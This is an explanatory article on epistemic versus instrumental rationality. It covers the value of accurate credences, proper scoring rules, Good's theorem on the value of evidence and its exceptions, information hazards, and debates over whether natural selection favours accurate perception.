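# Accurate beliefs and useful beliefs: epistemic versus instrumental rationality

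## Judging a belief by its accuracy and judging it by its effects

Epistemic rationality concerns what to believe given the evidence one has. Instrumental rationality concerns how to get what one wants. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists all use the distinction, because a belief can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, gives the case of an athlete who expects to do badly because she has overwhelming evidence that she is unlikely to do well. She would perform better if she were more optimistic, and she may even know this. Her belief is epistemically rational, but it predictably gets in the way of her goal.

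### The two definitions

Kelly defined both terms in a later paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), and the Harvard philosopher Selim Berker quotes the definitions in a course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011). People show epistemic rationality when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and refrain from believing what it makes improbable. Instrumental rationality is the kind one shows "in taking the means to one's ends". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". Those values include whatever the person cares about, including other people.

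In describing epistemic rationality, Kelly compares a belief with the evidence the believer has now, while Yudkowsky considers where the believer's methods lead over time. Combining the two accounts gives a workable definition of epistemic rationality as believing what one's evidence supports, by methods that make beliefs more accurate. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best achieves one's ends.

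Kelly argues in a 2003 paper that epistemic rationality is not just instrumental rationality in the service of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. He has no interest in whether Hubert Humphrey, the American politician, was an only child, and believing the truth about it would not serve any of his goals. Yet he can still have good evidence on the matter, and that evidence would still be a reason to believe. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that everyone has the goal of truth and that other goals sometimes outweigh it. Berker grants in a handout that this might account for truths a person would rather not know, but in the case of Humphrey's siblings there is no other goal to outweigh it.

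### Credence, accuracy and truth

Most beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain thinks rain is fairly likely. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth. One common measure of error squares the difference between the credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, a credence of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 and a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If it stays dry, the credence of 0.8 does worse, with an error of 0.64 against 0.25.

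Being rational does not guarantee being accurate. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, describes someone whose credence that a coin will land heads is 0.6, when the actual chance is 0.3. If a friend offers this person an even bet of $10, backing heads is the rational choice, because it gains $2 on average according to the person's credence. But given the actual chance, backing heads loses $4 on average, and the best policy would have been to back tails. A mistaken credence is therefore enough to make a choice that is sensible given what the person believes differ from the best choice available.

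Accuracy also differs from truth, because a theory that is strictly false can still predict very well. *The Evolution of Misbelief*, by the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes a hypothetical computer program that solves physics problems with Newton's mechanics. For practical purposes, the program gives the right answer about an apple falling from a tree. It runs just as smoothly when asked for the mass of an apple moving close to the speed of light, but its answer is wrong. Newton's theory is not exactly true, but its errors are too small to notice across a wide range of ordinary speeds and weights.

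In simple cases, nothing predicts better than the truth. *Instrumentalism Revisited* (Sober, 1999) gives the example of estimating the average height of corn plants in a field. An estimate, θ, is tested by repeatedly measuring ten plants and comparing their average with θ. If μ is the real average of the whole field and σ² is the variance of the heights, the average squared error is σ²/10 + (θ − μ)². The first term comes from chance differences in which ten plants are measured, and no choice of θ changes it. The second term is zero only when θ equals μ, so the true average gives the smallest error.

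People who want good predictions may sometimes do better by not aiming at the truth. Sober illustrates this with a passenger at a bus terminal who wants to get to Fred's house. One of the buses numbered 1 to 10 goes right to Fred's door, but the passenger doesn't know which, and the other nine go very far away. Buses 11 to 20 all stop near the house. If the nine bad buses end ten miles from Fred and the high-numbered ones end half a mile from him, a random low-numbered bus leaves the passenger nine miles away on average, compared with half a mile for any high-numbered bus. Searching for the exactly true theory can be like taking a low-numbered bus when the chance of finding that theory is small and the near misses predict badly. Sober also notes that some theories in mathematical physics that people take to be true are too hard to compute with, so applied mathematicians use shortcuts and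 idealisations instead.

### What it means for a belief to be useful

"Useful" is a looser word than "accurate", with at least three meanings. A useful belief may help a person achieve their goals, make them feel better, or raise their fitness, meaning their expected success in surviving and reproducing. Writers on this subject switch between these meanings more often than they should.

A man who has decided never to have children may falsely believe that his contraception cannot fail. The belief spares him worry, but it works against his goal because he takes no further precautions. It also raises his reproductive fitness, because he is more likely to father a child. Whether the belief "serves" him depends on whether that means his comfort, his goal or his fitness.

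McKay and Dennett insist that happiness is different from fitness. They discuss a patient known as BX, a gifted musician left quadriplegic by a car accident. His partner cut off all contact and soon began a new relationship, but BX became convinced that she was still faithful to him. The clinician who reported the case thought that the delusion protected him from despair. That is plausible, but it is a single case, explained after the fact, and BX also had severe head injuries that might have caused the delusion without it serving any purpose. Even if the delusion did comfort him, it doesn't follow that it helped him survive or reproduce. Conversely, natural selection will favour whatever is most likely to produce more surviving grandchildren, even if it is painful.

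### Four combinations

If a useful belief is one that helps a person get what he or she wants, a belief can be accurate and useful, accurate but not useful, useful but not accurate, or neither. All four kinds occur in everyday life.

| | Useful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Believing that the bookcase is by the far wall, where it is, and going straight to the book | Believing, correctly, that the hero dies at the end of a film one is about to see |
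| **Inaccurate** | Believing that it is 7:40 when it is 7:30, because the clock is fast, and so catching the bus | Believing in a bookcase that isn't there and going to it for a book |

Yudkowsky compares a belief to a map and the world to the territory. Someone who walks over to a bookcase that isn't there has a bad map. But a true belief can also have bad effects. In his 2003 paper, Kelly says he has a positive goal of not believing the truth about how certain films end. Knowing the ending would only spoil his evening, but that is enough to make the belief harmful.

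The clock adapts a device that McKay and Dennett made up. Their alarm clock sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night and corrects itself later in the day, which gives its owner a little extra time to get going. It stops working once the owner catches on. They looked for real products that benefit people by misinforming them and found hardly any. The nearest was the car mirror that makes other vehicles look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from its wider view, and the distortion is only a side effect. For any belief in the bottom left of the table, it is likewise worth checking whether the person benefited because the belief was wrong or because of something that happened to come with it.

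### The belief, the habit behind it and the act of acquiring it

The philosopher Stephen Stich, who doubts that true belief is as valuable as most people think, invented a story about a traveller called Harry, which Loewer retells. Harry believes his flight leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight. He misses it and the plane crashes, so his false belief saves his life.

Loewer uses a pack of cards to explain why Harry's luck is a poor guide to the value of getting departure times right. One gamble pays $1,000 on any card except an ace and loses $1,000 on an ace. Another does the opposite. The second gamble wins if an ace comes up, but before the draw the first has an expected value of about $846 and the second has an expected loss of the same amount. A true belief about the departure time is like the first gamble, since planes very rarely crash. Harry's mistake turned out well, but a habit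 of making such mistakes would make him miss a great many flights and save him from almost no crashes.

It matters whether one is assessing a single belief or the habit or process that produced it. Stich (1991), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, assesses the process. He imagines a powerful genie who offers to change the way our minds form and revise beliefs, and asks which changes we would want. He thinks most people, on reflection, would not be especially tempted by more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He also describes a test due to the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if the psychological process behind it yields a high enough share of true beliefs. A process that passes this test can still produce some false ones. McKay and Dennett point out that even someone who updated flawlessly on all the evidence would sometimes believe a skilful liar.

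A bad process can also lead to a true belief. Kelly describes a man who has strong evidence that today will be a bad day and believes it, but only because he is gloomy by temperament and would have believed it without the evidence. His belief fits his evidence, but he is not being epistemically rational, because the evidence is not why he believes it.

Kelly describes a subtler case, in which someone always believes exactly what her evidence supports but chooses what to investigate by what she would like to find. She keeps investigating only when the evidence so far is unwelcome, hoping that it will change. Over the years her beliefs drift towards the pleasant ones while still matching her evidence. Kelly takes this to show that wanting useful beliefs is compatible with perfect epistemic rationality. I think this person is less rational by Yudkowsky's definition, because she never checks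 her pleasant mistakes.

The act of getting oneself to hold a belief can be judged separately from the belief itself. In an example Kelly borrows from the philosopher Richard Feldman, someone offers me a large sum of money to believe that the lights are on in my office, so I go and switch them on. The act is instrumentally rational, and the resulting belief is epistemically rational because the lights really are on. A parent who can't sleep for worry and phones to check that a child has arrived safely is doing something similar, except that the call changes only the parent's evidence. But if an eccentric offers a fortune to anyone who believes that the moon is hollow, visiting a good hypnotist may be sensible even though the resulting belief has no evidence behind it. Philosophers dispute whether the fortune could ever count in favour of the belief itself.

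This is different from wishful thinking, which Kelly describes roughly as believing something because things would be better if it were true. The hypnotist's client wants to believe that the moon is hollow, but she doesn't care whether it is.

### Believing something and acting as if it were true

People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. McKay and Dennett use this example to warn against inferring beliefs from behaviour. The pedestrian correctly believes that a car might be coming, and looking takes only a second. If she had to bet her life on whether a car was coming, she might well bet that none was. Cautious behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a false belief, and many apparent cases of useful error turn out to be accurate beliefs combined with a cautious policy.

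Several philosophers have names for acting as if something were true. Kelly calls it supposing. Planners who think a disaster unlikely may still suppose, when preparing, that it will happen, and whether they should depends on the expected consequences. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the work of the philosopher Patrick Bondy describes a similar distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, that it is true, and nobody can summon that feeling at will. To accept something is to be willing to treat it as true when deliberating, which a person can simply decide to do. Kelly's *Online Papers*, a list of his abstracts, sets a stricter standard for taking something for granted. One should do so only if one knows it to be true, and only when the expected benefit is greater than that of not doing so.

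An engineer who uses Newton's equations to design a bridge acts as if they were exactly true but need not believe that they are. Similarly, an athlete can train and pace herself as if she expects to win while privately expecting to lose. If optimism helps only by improving her training and pacing, she can get the benefit without a false belief, but pretending won't give her a calm that only real confidence brings. Experiments are needed to find out which of these explains the benefit, and the same question arises for most beliefs that people defend as useful errors.

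### Belief-independent worlds

In a belief-independent world, the facts and payoffs stay the same whatever anyone believes about them. Beliefs matter there only because they guide what people do. Harry's belief about his flight affects where he is at eight o'clock, but not when the plane leaves or whether it crashes.

The athlete is not in a world like this, because her expectations about her performance change how well she performs. The film is an exception for a different reason. The viewer's beliefs don't change the ending, but they do change the payoff, because the pleasure of watching depends on not knowing how it ends. BX's delusion likewise comforted him without changing the facts.

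The fast clock is harder to classify. The bus's departure time and the value of catching it don't depend on what the sleeper believes, and a false belief about the time helps her only because she dawdles when she knows the right time. Someone who got up when she needed to would gain nothing from the error and might lose ten minutes of sleep. So a false belief can still be useful in a belief-independent world, either by making up for another failing in the person who holds it or, as with Harry, by luck. People who choose sensibly based on their beliefs have no such failing, and luck doesn't make false beliefs more useful than true ones in the long run. This is a large part of why accuracy is usually useful when the facts don't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

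## Why accurate beliefs usually serve the people who hold them

In a belief-independent world, where beliefs matter only through the choices they guide, decision theory can be used to work out how much a belief is worth. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standards of the person choosing. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her credence that it will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives a common rule of rational choice: choose an act with the highest expected utility.

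Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, applies the rule to Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. Leaving it has a utility of −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is x, taking it has an expected utility of −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −4x. Taking it is better when x is above 2/5. This is her decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given these utilities.

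Nothing else about her credence matters for this decision. She takes the umbrella and stays equally dry whether her credence is 0.45 or 0.95. If the real chance of rain is 0.5, the lower credence is far more accurate, but she gains nothing from that. Accuracy gives her an advantage only when she has to use the same credence for many different decisions.

### The price of a ticket

Suppose a ticket costs t and pays 1 if a certain event happens, and the true chance of the event is 0.8. On average the ticket brings in 0.8, so it is worth buying at any price below that. A person with credence q in the event buys whenever q is above t, so the price is her decision threshold.

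Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event with a probability of 0.8 occurs, so it is worth 0.8 on average. At a price of 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.95 buys it and loses 0.1 on average. Someone with a credence of 0.85 is also wrong, but she doesn't buy it and loses nothing. At a price of 0.83, she would buy it and lose 0.03 on average, while someone with a credence of 0.6, who is much further from the truth, would refuse and lose nothing. For a single known price, a less accurate credence can therefore do as well as a more accurate one, or better.

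But people usually form beliefs before they know what they will use them for. As Levinstein points out, a credence in rain might settle whether to take an umbrella, whether to drive instead of walking, or whether to accept a bet. So let the price be unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If q is above the true chance p, the person makes a mistake only when the price falls between p and q, and the mistake costs her t − p. If q is below p, she wrongly refuses tickets priced between q and p, and each refusal costs her p − t in missed gains. Either way, the cost rises steadily from zero, when the price equals p, to the full size of her error, when the price equals q. On a graph this makes a triangle whose base and height are both the size of the error, and its area is the average loss:

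average loss = (q − p)²/2

If p is 0.8, a person with a credence of 0.95 loses 0.15²/2 = 0.01125 on average, and a person with a credence of 0.85 loses 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. An error three times as large costs nine times as much, because it makes a bad purchase three times as likely and the average loss on a bad purchase three times as large. Both losses are small compared with the 0.32 that a person with exactly the right credence earns on average from these offers. Even someone with a credence of 0.5 earns 0.275 on average.

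The same calculation works without mentioning chances. If the event happens, the person regrets every ticket she refused, at prices between q and 1, and her average loss is (1 − q)²/2. If it doesn't happen, she regrets every ticket she bought, and her average loss is q²/2. These losses are half the squared errors used earlier to measure inaccuracy. Levinstein describes a bet that pays $2 at a price drawn evenly from $0 to $2, for which the average loss equals the squared error. So if someone expects decisions like these but doesn't yet know which ones, a credence's squared error measures her average loss from acting on it.

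### When some decisions matter more than others

Few people face thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The statistician M. J. Schervish dealt with the general case in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and Levinstein restates his theorem in terms of the decisions a person expects to make. Let w(t) be how much decisions with threshold t matter to her, which is how likely she is to face one multiplied by what is at stake in it. Her average loss from a credence of q is then:

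- if the event happens, ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, taken from t = q to t = 1
- if it doesn't happen, ∫ t w(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = q

Setting w(t) to 1 gives the ticket example again. Schervish proved that any loss of this form is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule measures how far a credence is from the truth, and it is proper if a person never expects another credence to score better than her own. If w is above zero almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, meaning she expects every other credence to score worse. Conversely, every proper rule, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, comes from some w.

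Some natural measures of inaccuracy are not proper. Suppose an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and one is drawn at random. The sensible credence is 1/3 in each colour. If inaccuracy is the total distance between credences and truth, these credences are off by 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while credences of 0 in every colour are off by only 1. Many philosophers who treat accuracy as valuable in itself want to rule out measures like this one, but struggle to justify this on grounds of accuracy alone. Levinstein rules them out on practical grounds, because someone who acts on her credences will judge them by their expected losses, and those losses always form a proper rule.

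The two integrals imply that when the true chance is p, a credence of q has an expected loss equal to the integral of |t − p| w(t) over the thresholds between p and q. This loss can't be negative, so no mix of decisions makes a wrong credence do better on average than the right one. Moving the credence further from p in the same direction never reduces the loss. But when two errors are in opposite directions, the smaller one can produce the larger loss. If the true chance is 0.8 and every ticket on offer costs between 0.8 and 0.9, a credence of 0.7 leads to no loss, while a credence of 0.85 is closer to the truth but leads to an expected loss on tickets priced below 0.85.

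Which errors matter therefore depends on the subject. For Levinstein, the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance that his house will burn down in the next year matters because it affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has no practical effect. For rain, it mostly matters whether his credence is on the right side of about 0.5. He would give accuracy about rain far more weight than accuracy about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

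On this account, an accurate credence about Hubert Humphrey's siblings is worth almost nothing to Kelly, so average losses don't explain why evidence about them would still give him a reason to believe. Levinstein presents his account as a practical source of accuracy's value and leaves open whether accuracy is also valuable in some other way.

### Why free evidence helps

The losses so far depend on the gap between a person's credence and the true chance. She usually doesn't know the true chance, but she can gather evidence. In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides.

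Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. Suppose a bettor can work out the probability that a horse will win given that the champion jockey is riding it, and also the probability given that fact and many others. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, so it is unclear why she should base her bet on the one that uses more evidence. Good's answer was that she should expect to do at least as well by using the extra evidence.

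Others had reached similar results before him. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 in the event and can read a free forecast before deciding whether to buy the ticket. She thinks a good forecast and a bad one are equally likely. A good one would raise her credence to 0.95, and a bad one would lower it to 0.65. The table gives her expected gain at four prices.

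| Price | Deciding now | Reading the forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At a price of 0.9, she would refuse the ticket without the forecast. If she reads the forecast, half the time she buys, with an expected gain of 0.05, and the other half she still refuses. At a price of 0.5, she would buy after either forecast, so reading it makes no difference.

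The proof generalises this. Suppose an observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. For each act j and each result k, let f(j, k) be the person's credence that k will occur multiplied by the expected utility of j if it does. The expected utility of choosing j without looking is the sum of f(j, k) over all the results, so the two policies compare as follows:

- deciding now: the largest value, over all the acts, of Σₖ f(j, k)
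- looking first: Σₖ of the largest value of f(j, k) for each result

Let j* be the best act without looking. Someone who looks first can still choose j* after any result, and she will choose something else only if it has a higher expected utility given that result. Each term in the sum for looking first is therefore at least as large as f(j*, k), so the total is at least as large as the total for j*. The two policies are equal only if some single act is best after every result she thinks possible. In the ticket example at 0.9, buying has f-values of 0.025 for a good forecast and −0.125 for a bad one, and refusing has 0 for both. Buying without looking totals −0.1, so her best choice without looking is to refuse, which totals 0. If she looks first, she can buy only after a good forecast, for a total of 0.025.

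Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government choosing tax schemes to maximise the total after-tax income of the United States. Picking the best scheme for each state can't do worse than imposing the best single scheme nationwide, because the government could pick that same scheme for every state.

If the price is unknown and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecast is worth 0.01125 on average. This equals the average loss from an error of 0.15, because someone who ignores the forecast stays at 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.95 or 0.65. She should therefore pay up to 0.01125 for the forecast.

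Which evidence is worth having also depends on the decisions ahead. Levinstein imagines Alice, who has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team will win. She can either find out who is pitching, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. If she measures her losses by squared error, she should find out who is pitching. If the decisions that matter most have thresholds near 0 or 1, as they do under the logarithmic score, she should take the 20% chance.

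The theorem doesn't guarantee that evidence will help on a given occasion. If the ticket costs 0.9 and the forecast is good, she buys it because her credence that it will pay out is 0.95, but by her own estimate she still has a 5% chance of losing the 0.9.

Good calculates expected gains from the person's own credences, which may be wrong. Suppose the forecaster is only guessing and the true chance is 0.8 whatever the forecast. The person still expects to gain 0.025 by reading the forecast when the price is 0.9. But she will buy half the time and lose 0.1 on average each time, so reading it costs her 0.05 on average. Good proved that anyone who reasons consistently will expect free evidence to be worth having. Showing that it really is worth having also requires assuming that the person is roughly right about how reliable her sources are.

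### Where the theorem fails

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual defence of the theorem, which is that learning has a hidden drawback in the apparent exceptions. This is true of some exceptions. If a person could always collect one more piece of free evidence and put off deciding, she would never buy a ticket at all, and Skyrms points out that Good's proof doesn't cover such a policy. Skyrms also recalls a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and checks that it's dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

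Good also assumes that the person knows she will learn from the evidence and then choose well. Ulysses doesn't believe this about himself. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless while they are still dangerous. According to Skyrms, the theorem depends on whether a person now trusts her possible future credences. If she supposes that she will come to have a credence of 0.1 that the rocks are dangerous, her credence now, on that supposition, should also be 0.1. If all her expected changes of belief pass this test, the theorem holds even when she couldn't put into words what she had learned. Ulysses fails the test, so he is right to have himself tied up.

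#### Evidence a person can't identify

A stranger exception comes from Ahmed and Salow, who adapt an example by Timothy Williamson. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a simpler version. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance from a distance shows only that the hand is at its real position or one of the two next to it. A bettor can back odd or even, winning 0.4 if she is right and losing 0.6 if she is wrong. Without looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and refuses both bets. Suppose the hand is at 1. A glance leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities, and because two of the three are even, she backs even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so she can work out before looking that a glance will lose her 0.6.

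Good's proof doesn't apply here because it requires the possible results of an observation to exclude one another. These results overlap, and the bettor can't tell exactly which one she has received. If she could, she would know where the hand was.

One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this isn't obvious, and that a principle as simple as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that a glance would leave her more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. They accept that the theorem can then hold, but the problem remains if she gives each neighbour a credence above 0.25 and the bets are priced accordingly. The exception therefore requires a rather special kind of blurred perception, and it has little bearing on ordinary evidence such as weather forecasts.

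#### People who weight risks

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that looking for more evidence isn't always instrumentally rational, because the evidence may be misleading. Her argument draws on a theory in which people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains how to calculate this "risk-weighted" expected utility. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a gain with a chance of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

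Ye gives a worked example with two lotteries:

| | Chance 1/6 | Chance 1/3 | Chance 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Riskier lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The riskier lottery has the higher expected utility, about 1.17 compared with 0.67 for the safer one. A person who squares the chances values the safer lottery at (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28, and the riskier one at −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so she prefers the safer one.

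Suppose she can take a free test that shows whether the outcome is in the last column. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, the first two columns have chances of 1/3 and 2/3, and she values the safer lottery at about 1.11 and the riskier at about 1.22, so she will switch to the riskier one. Taking the test therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing the riskier lottery now. She currently values that lottery at half as much as the safer one, so she should refuse the test.

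According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, the decision theorist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the theorem fails for any theory that lets people's preferences depend on outcomes that are the same whichever option they choose, like the zeros in the last column.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the theorem or the preferences. A critic of the preferences can say that such a person would pay to be kept ignorant, so others could exploit her. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that real people don't meet bookmakers who know their preferences and charge for withholding information. Ye thinks the trouble comes from changing plans halfway. If the person takes the test but sticks to the plan that looks best beforehand, keeping the safer lottery whatever the result, the test can't hurt her.

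Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might be epistemically irrational even when it is instrumentally rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a person who gives extra weight to worse outcomes can also have good epistemic grounds for refusing evidence, because she may prefer a safe, middling credence to a chance of ending up badly wrong. They leave open whether to give up this weighting or the idea that one should always want free evidence.

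#### Choices that are evidence about the world

Skyrms finds another exception in Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box because they judge an act by what it indicates about the world, and taking one box indicates that the million is there.

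Suppose the chooser may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable with people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Good's theorem still holds for causal decision theorists, who count only the effects of an act.

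### Information hazards

People have more ordinary reasons for not wanting to know things. The article *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* takes several examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a classification of the harms that knowledge can do. A student trying to finish a thesis may be better off not knowing where the best parties are. Learning that a close friend has died can lead to a dangerous depression. In the Soviet Union, knowing that Stalin's wife hadn't died of appendicitis could help a person understand certain people's motives, but it was extremely dangerous if the secret police visited.

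Knowledge does harm in a different way in each of these examples. The student's problem is like that of Ulysses, since a student who could resist the parties would lose nothing by knowing about them. The news of the death is painful in itself, before the bereaved person makes any choice. Levinstein leaves these effects out of his calculations, along with pleasant ones, such as the enjoyment someone gets from being confident that her colleagues like her. Knowing about Stalin's wife is dangerous because of what other people will do if they discover what one knows.

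None of this shows that a false belief would be better than no belief. The student can avoid asking about parties, and a filmgoer can avoid learning the ending without believing in a different one. An information hazard is usually a reason to avoid information, which is weaker than a reason to hold a false belief.

A belief can also change the facts it is about, which can cause difficulty even for someone who wants only accuracy. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a nearby summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, all ten will come out to play. If it is 1, each has a 1/2 chance of coming out.

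Suppose Emily measures her inaccuracy by adding up her squared errors. If she believes there is a child in front of her, the best she can do for the other ten children is a credence of 0.5 each, for a total error of 2.5. If she denies that the child is there, her error is 1 for that belief and 0 for the others, because she can be certain that the other ten will come out.

Konek and Levinstein grant that the false belief would make Emily more accurate overall. They still think she would be epistemically irrational to hold it, because a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world as it is. Emily faces this trade-off only because the children respond to what she thinks. It could not arise with the ticket, whose chance of paying is 0.8 whatever the buyer's credence.

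### Four conditions

If four conditions hold, more accurate beliefs are also more useful on average for people who learn from evidence as Good assumes and choose by expected utility. In each of the following cases, one of these conditions fails.

- The belief affects the believer only through his or her own choices. It doesn't comfort or frighten them, change how hard they try, or alter the facts. Optimism that makes an athlete perform better drops this condition.
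- Nobody else responds to the belief. This fails if a person who has convinced himself of something is better at convincing other people.
- Evidence and thought are free. When they take time or energy, a rough belief may be worth more than a precise one.
- The ends served are the believer's own. This fails if fitness is what counts, as it does in evolutionary versions of the argument.

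## Does natural selection favour seeing the world accurately?

Many scientists have assumed that natural selection favours accurate perception, because an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit is less likely to survive and reproduce. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer wrote in a textbook that "visual perception is useful only if it is reasonably accurate".

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. In his interface theory of perception, he compares what we see to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself has neither that colour nor that location. The desktop helps people use the computer because it hides the details of how files are stored. Hoffman thinks natural selection has given each species an interface that guides its actions without resembling the world. He suspects that even space and time are part of our interface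 rather than of reality.

His opponents hold that perception is largely veridical, meaning that it preserves real differences and orderings in the world, but they don't claim that it is complete. Humans see only a narrow band of light, but on this view a brighter surface within that band usually looks brighter.

### Why "good or bad" can beat "more or less"

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) argues against the interface theory but illustrates it well. A frog lays its eggs in brackish pools, and the eggs die if the water is too salty or too fresh. Suppose saltiness runs from 1 to 11, the payoffs to the frog are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and frogs can see only two colours.

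One frog sees pools with a salinity from 1 to 5 as red and pools from 6 to 11 as green. Its perception is veridical, since every green pool is saltier than every red one, but this hardly helps it, because green pools have an average payoff of 11 and red pools 9.2. Another frog sees pools from 4 to 8 as green and all the others as red. It can't tell very fresh water from very salty water, but it will lay its eggs in much better places, because its green pools have an average payoff of 17.6 and its red ones only 4.

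Knowing which pool is saltier doesn't reliably show which is better, because the payoff is highest at a middle level of saltiness. If saltier water were always better, the good pools would be the saltier ones, and the two frogs would see the same colours.

Payoffs that peak in the middle of a range are common. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of oxygen, which sustains human life only between 19.5% and 23.5%. Too much or too little blood glucose or ultraviolet light is also harmful.

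### Contests between ways of seeing

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested these ideas with evolutionary games, in which more successful strategies become more common. Agents meet in pairs and choose between three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. An agent called "truth" sees the exact amounts, while one called "simple" sees only whether each amount is above a threshold. Seeing more takes time and energy, so "simple" chooses first and uses less energy.

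The best threshold for "simple" is 100/√3, or about 58. By the formula in the paper, "simple" then gets an average of 69.7 units when it chooses first, before any deduction for gathering information. A blind choice would get 50.5 on average, and the best territory has 75.5. Knowing one yes-or-no fact about each territory therefore gives "simple" about three-quarters of the possible gain over a blind choice. "Truth" survived only when the deduction for information was small.

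This doesn't yet support the interface theory, because "simple" still sees the world in order. Every green territory has more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues therefore added a payoff that peaks at 50 units and falls on both sides, and had three strategies compete. "Truth" still saw exact amounts. A "critical realist" had three percepts, for low, medium and high amounts. An "interface" agent also had three percepts, but it sorted amounts by payoff, so low and high amounts could look the same.

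The "truth" agent won when gathering information reduced its expected payoff by less than about 4%, and the interface agent won when the reduction was larger. With 30 territories to look at, the interface agent won once the reduction passed 2.8%.

The model deducted the same amount for information from the payoffs of interface agents and critical realists, so the interface agent's advantage didn't depend on the size of that deduction. With no deduction, in a population of critical realists, the average payoff was about 60.2 for a critical realist, 63.2 for an interface agent and 65.7 for "truth". Critical realists died out whenever interface agents were present.

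Distorted perception beat accurate perception that was limited to the same small number of percepts, because the distorted kind used its percepts to mark differences in payoff. It didn't beat accurate perception without that limit. Mark and colleagues claim that natural selection can drive true perceptions to extinction, not that it always does.

### The attempt at a general proof

Prakash and colleagues make the much stronger claim that natural selection almost surely makes our perception of four kinds of structure in the world inaccurate. They count the possible payoff functions, which assign a payoff to each state of the world, that preserve each structure. One structure is the order from less to more. With three amounts of a resource and three possible payoffs, 10 of the 27 possible functions preserve this order, meaning that the payoff never falls as the amount rises. With ten amounts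 and ten payoffs, only 92,378 of the ten billion functions do, or about 1 in 108,000. The share approaches zero as the numbers of amounts and payoffs grow. They prove similar results for the other three structures, including one that matters for perceiving rotations.

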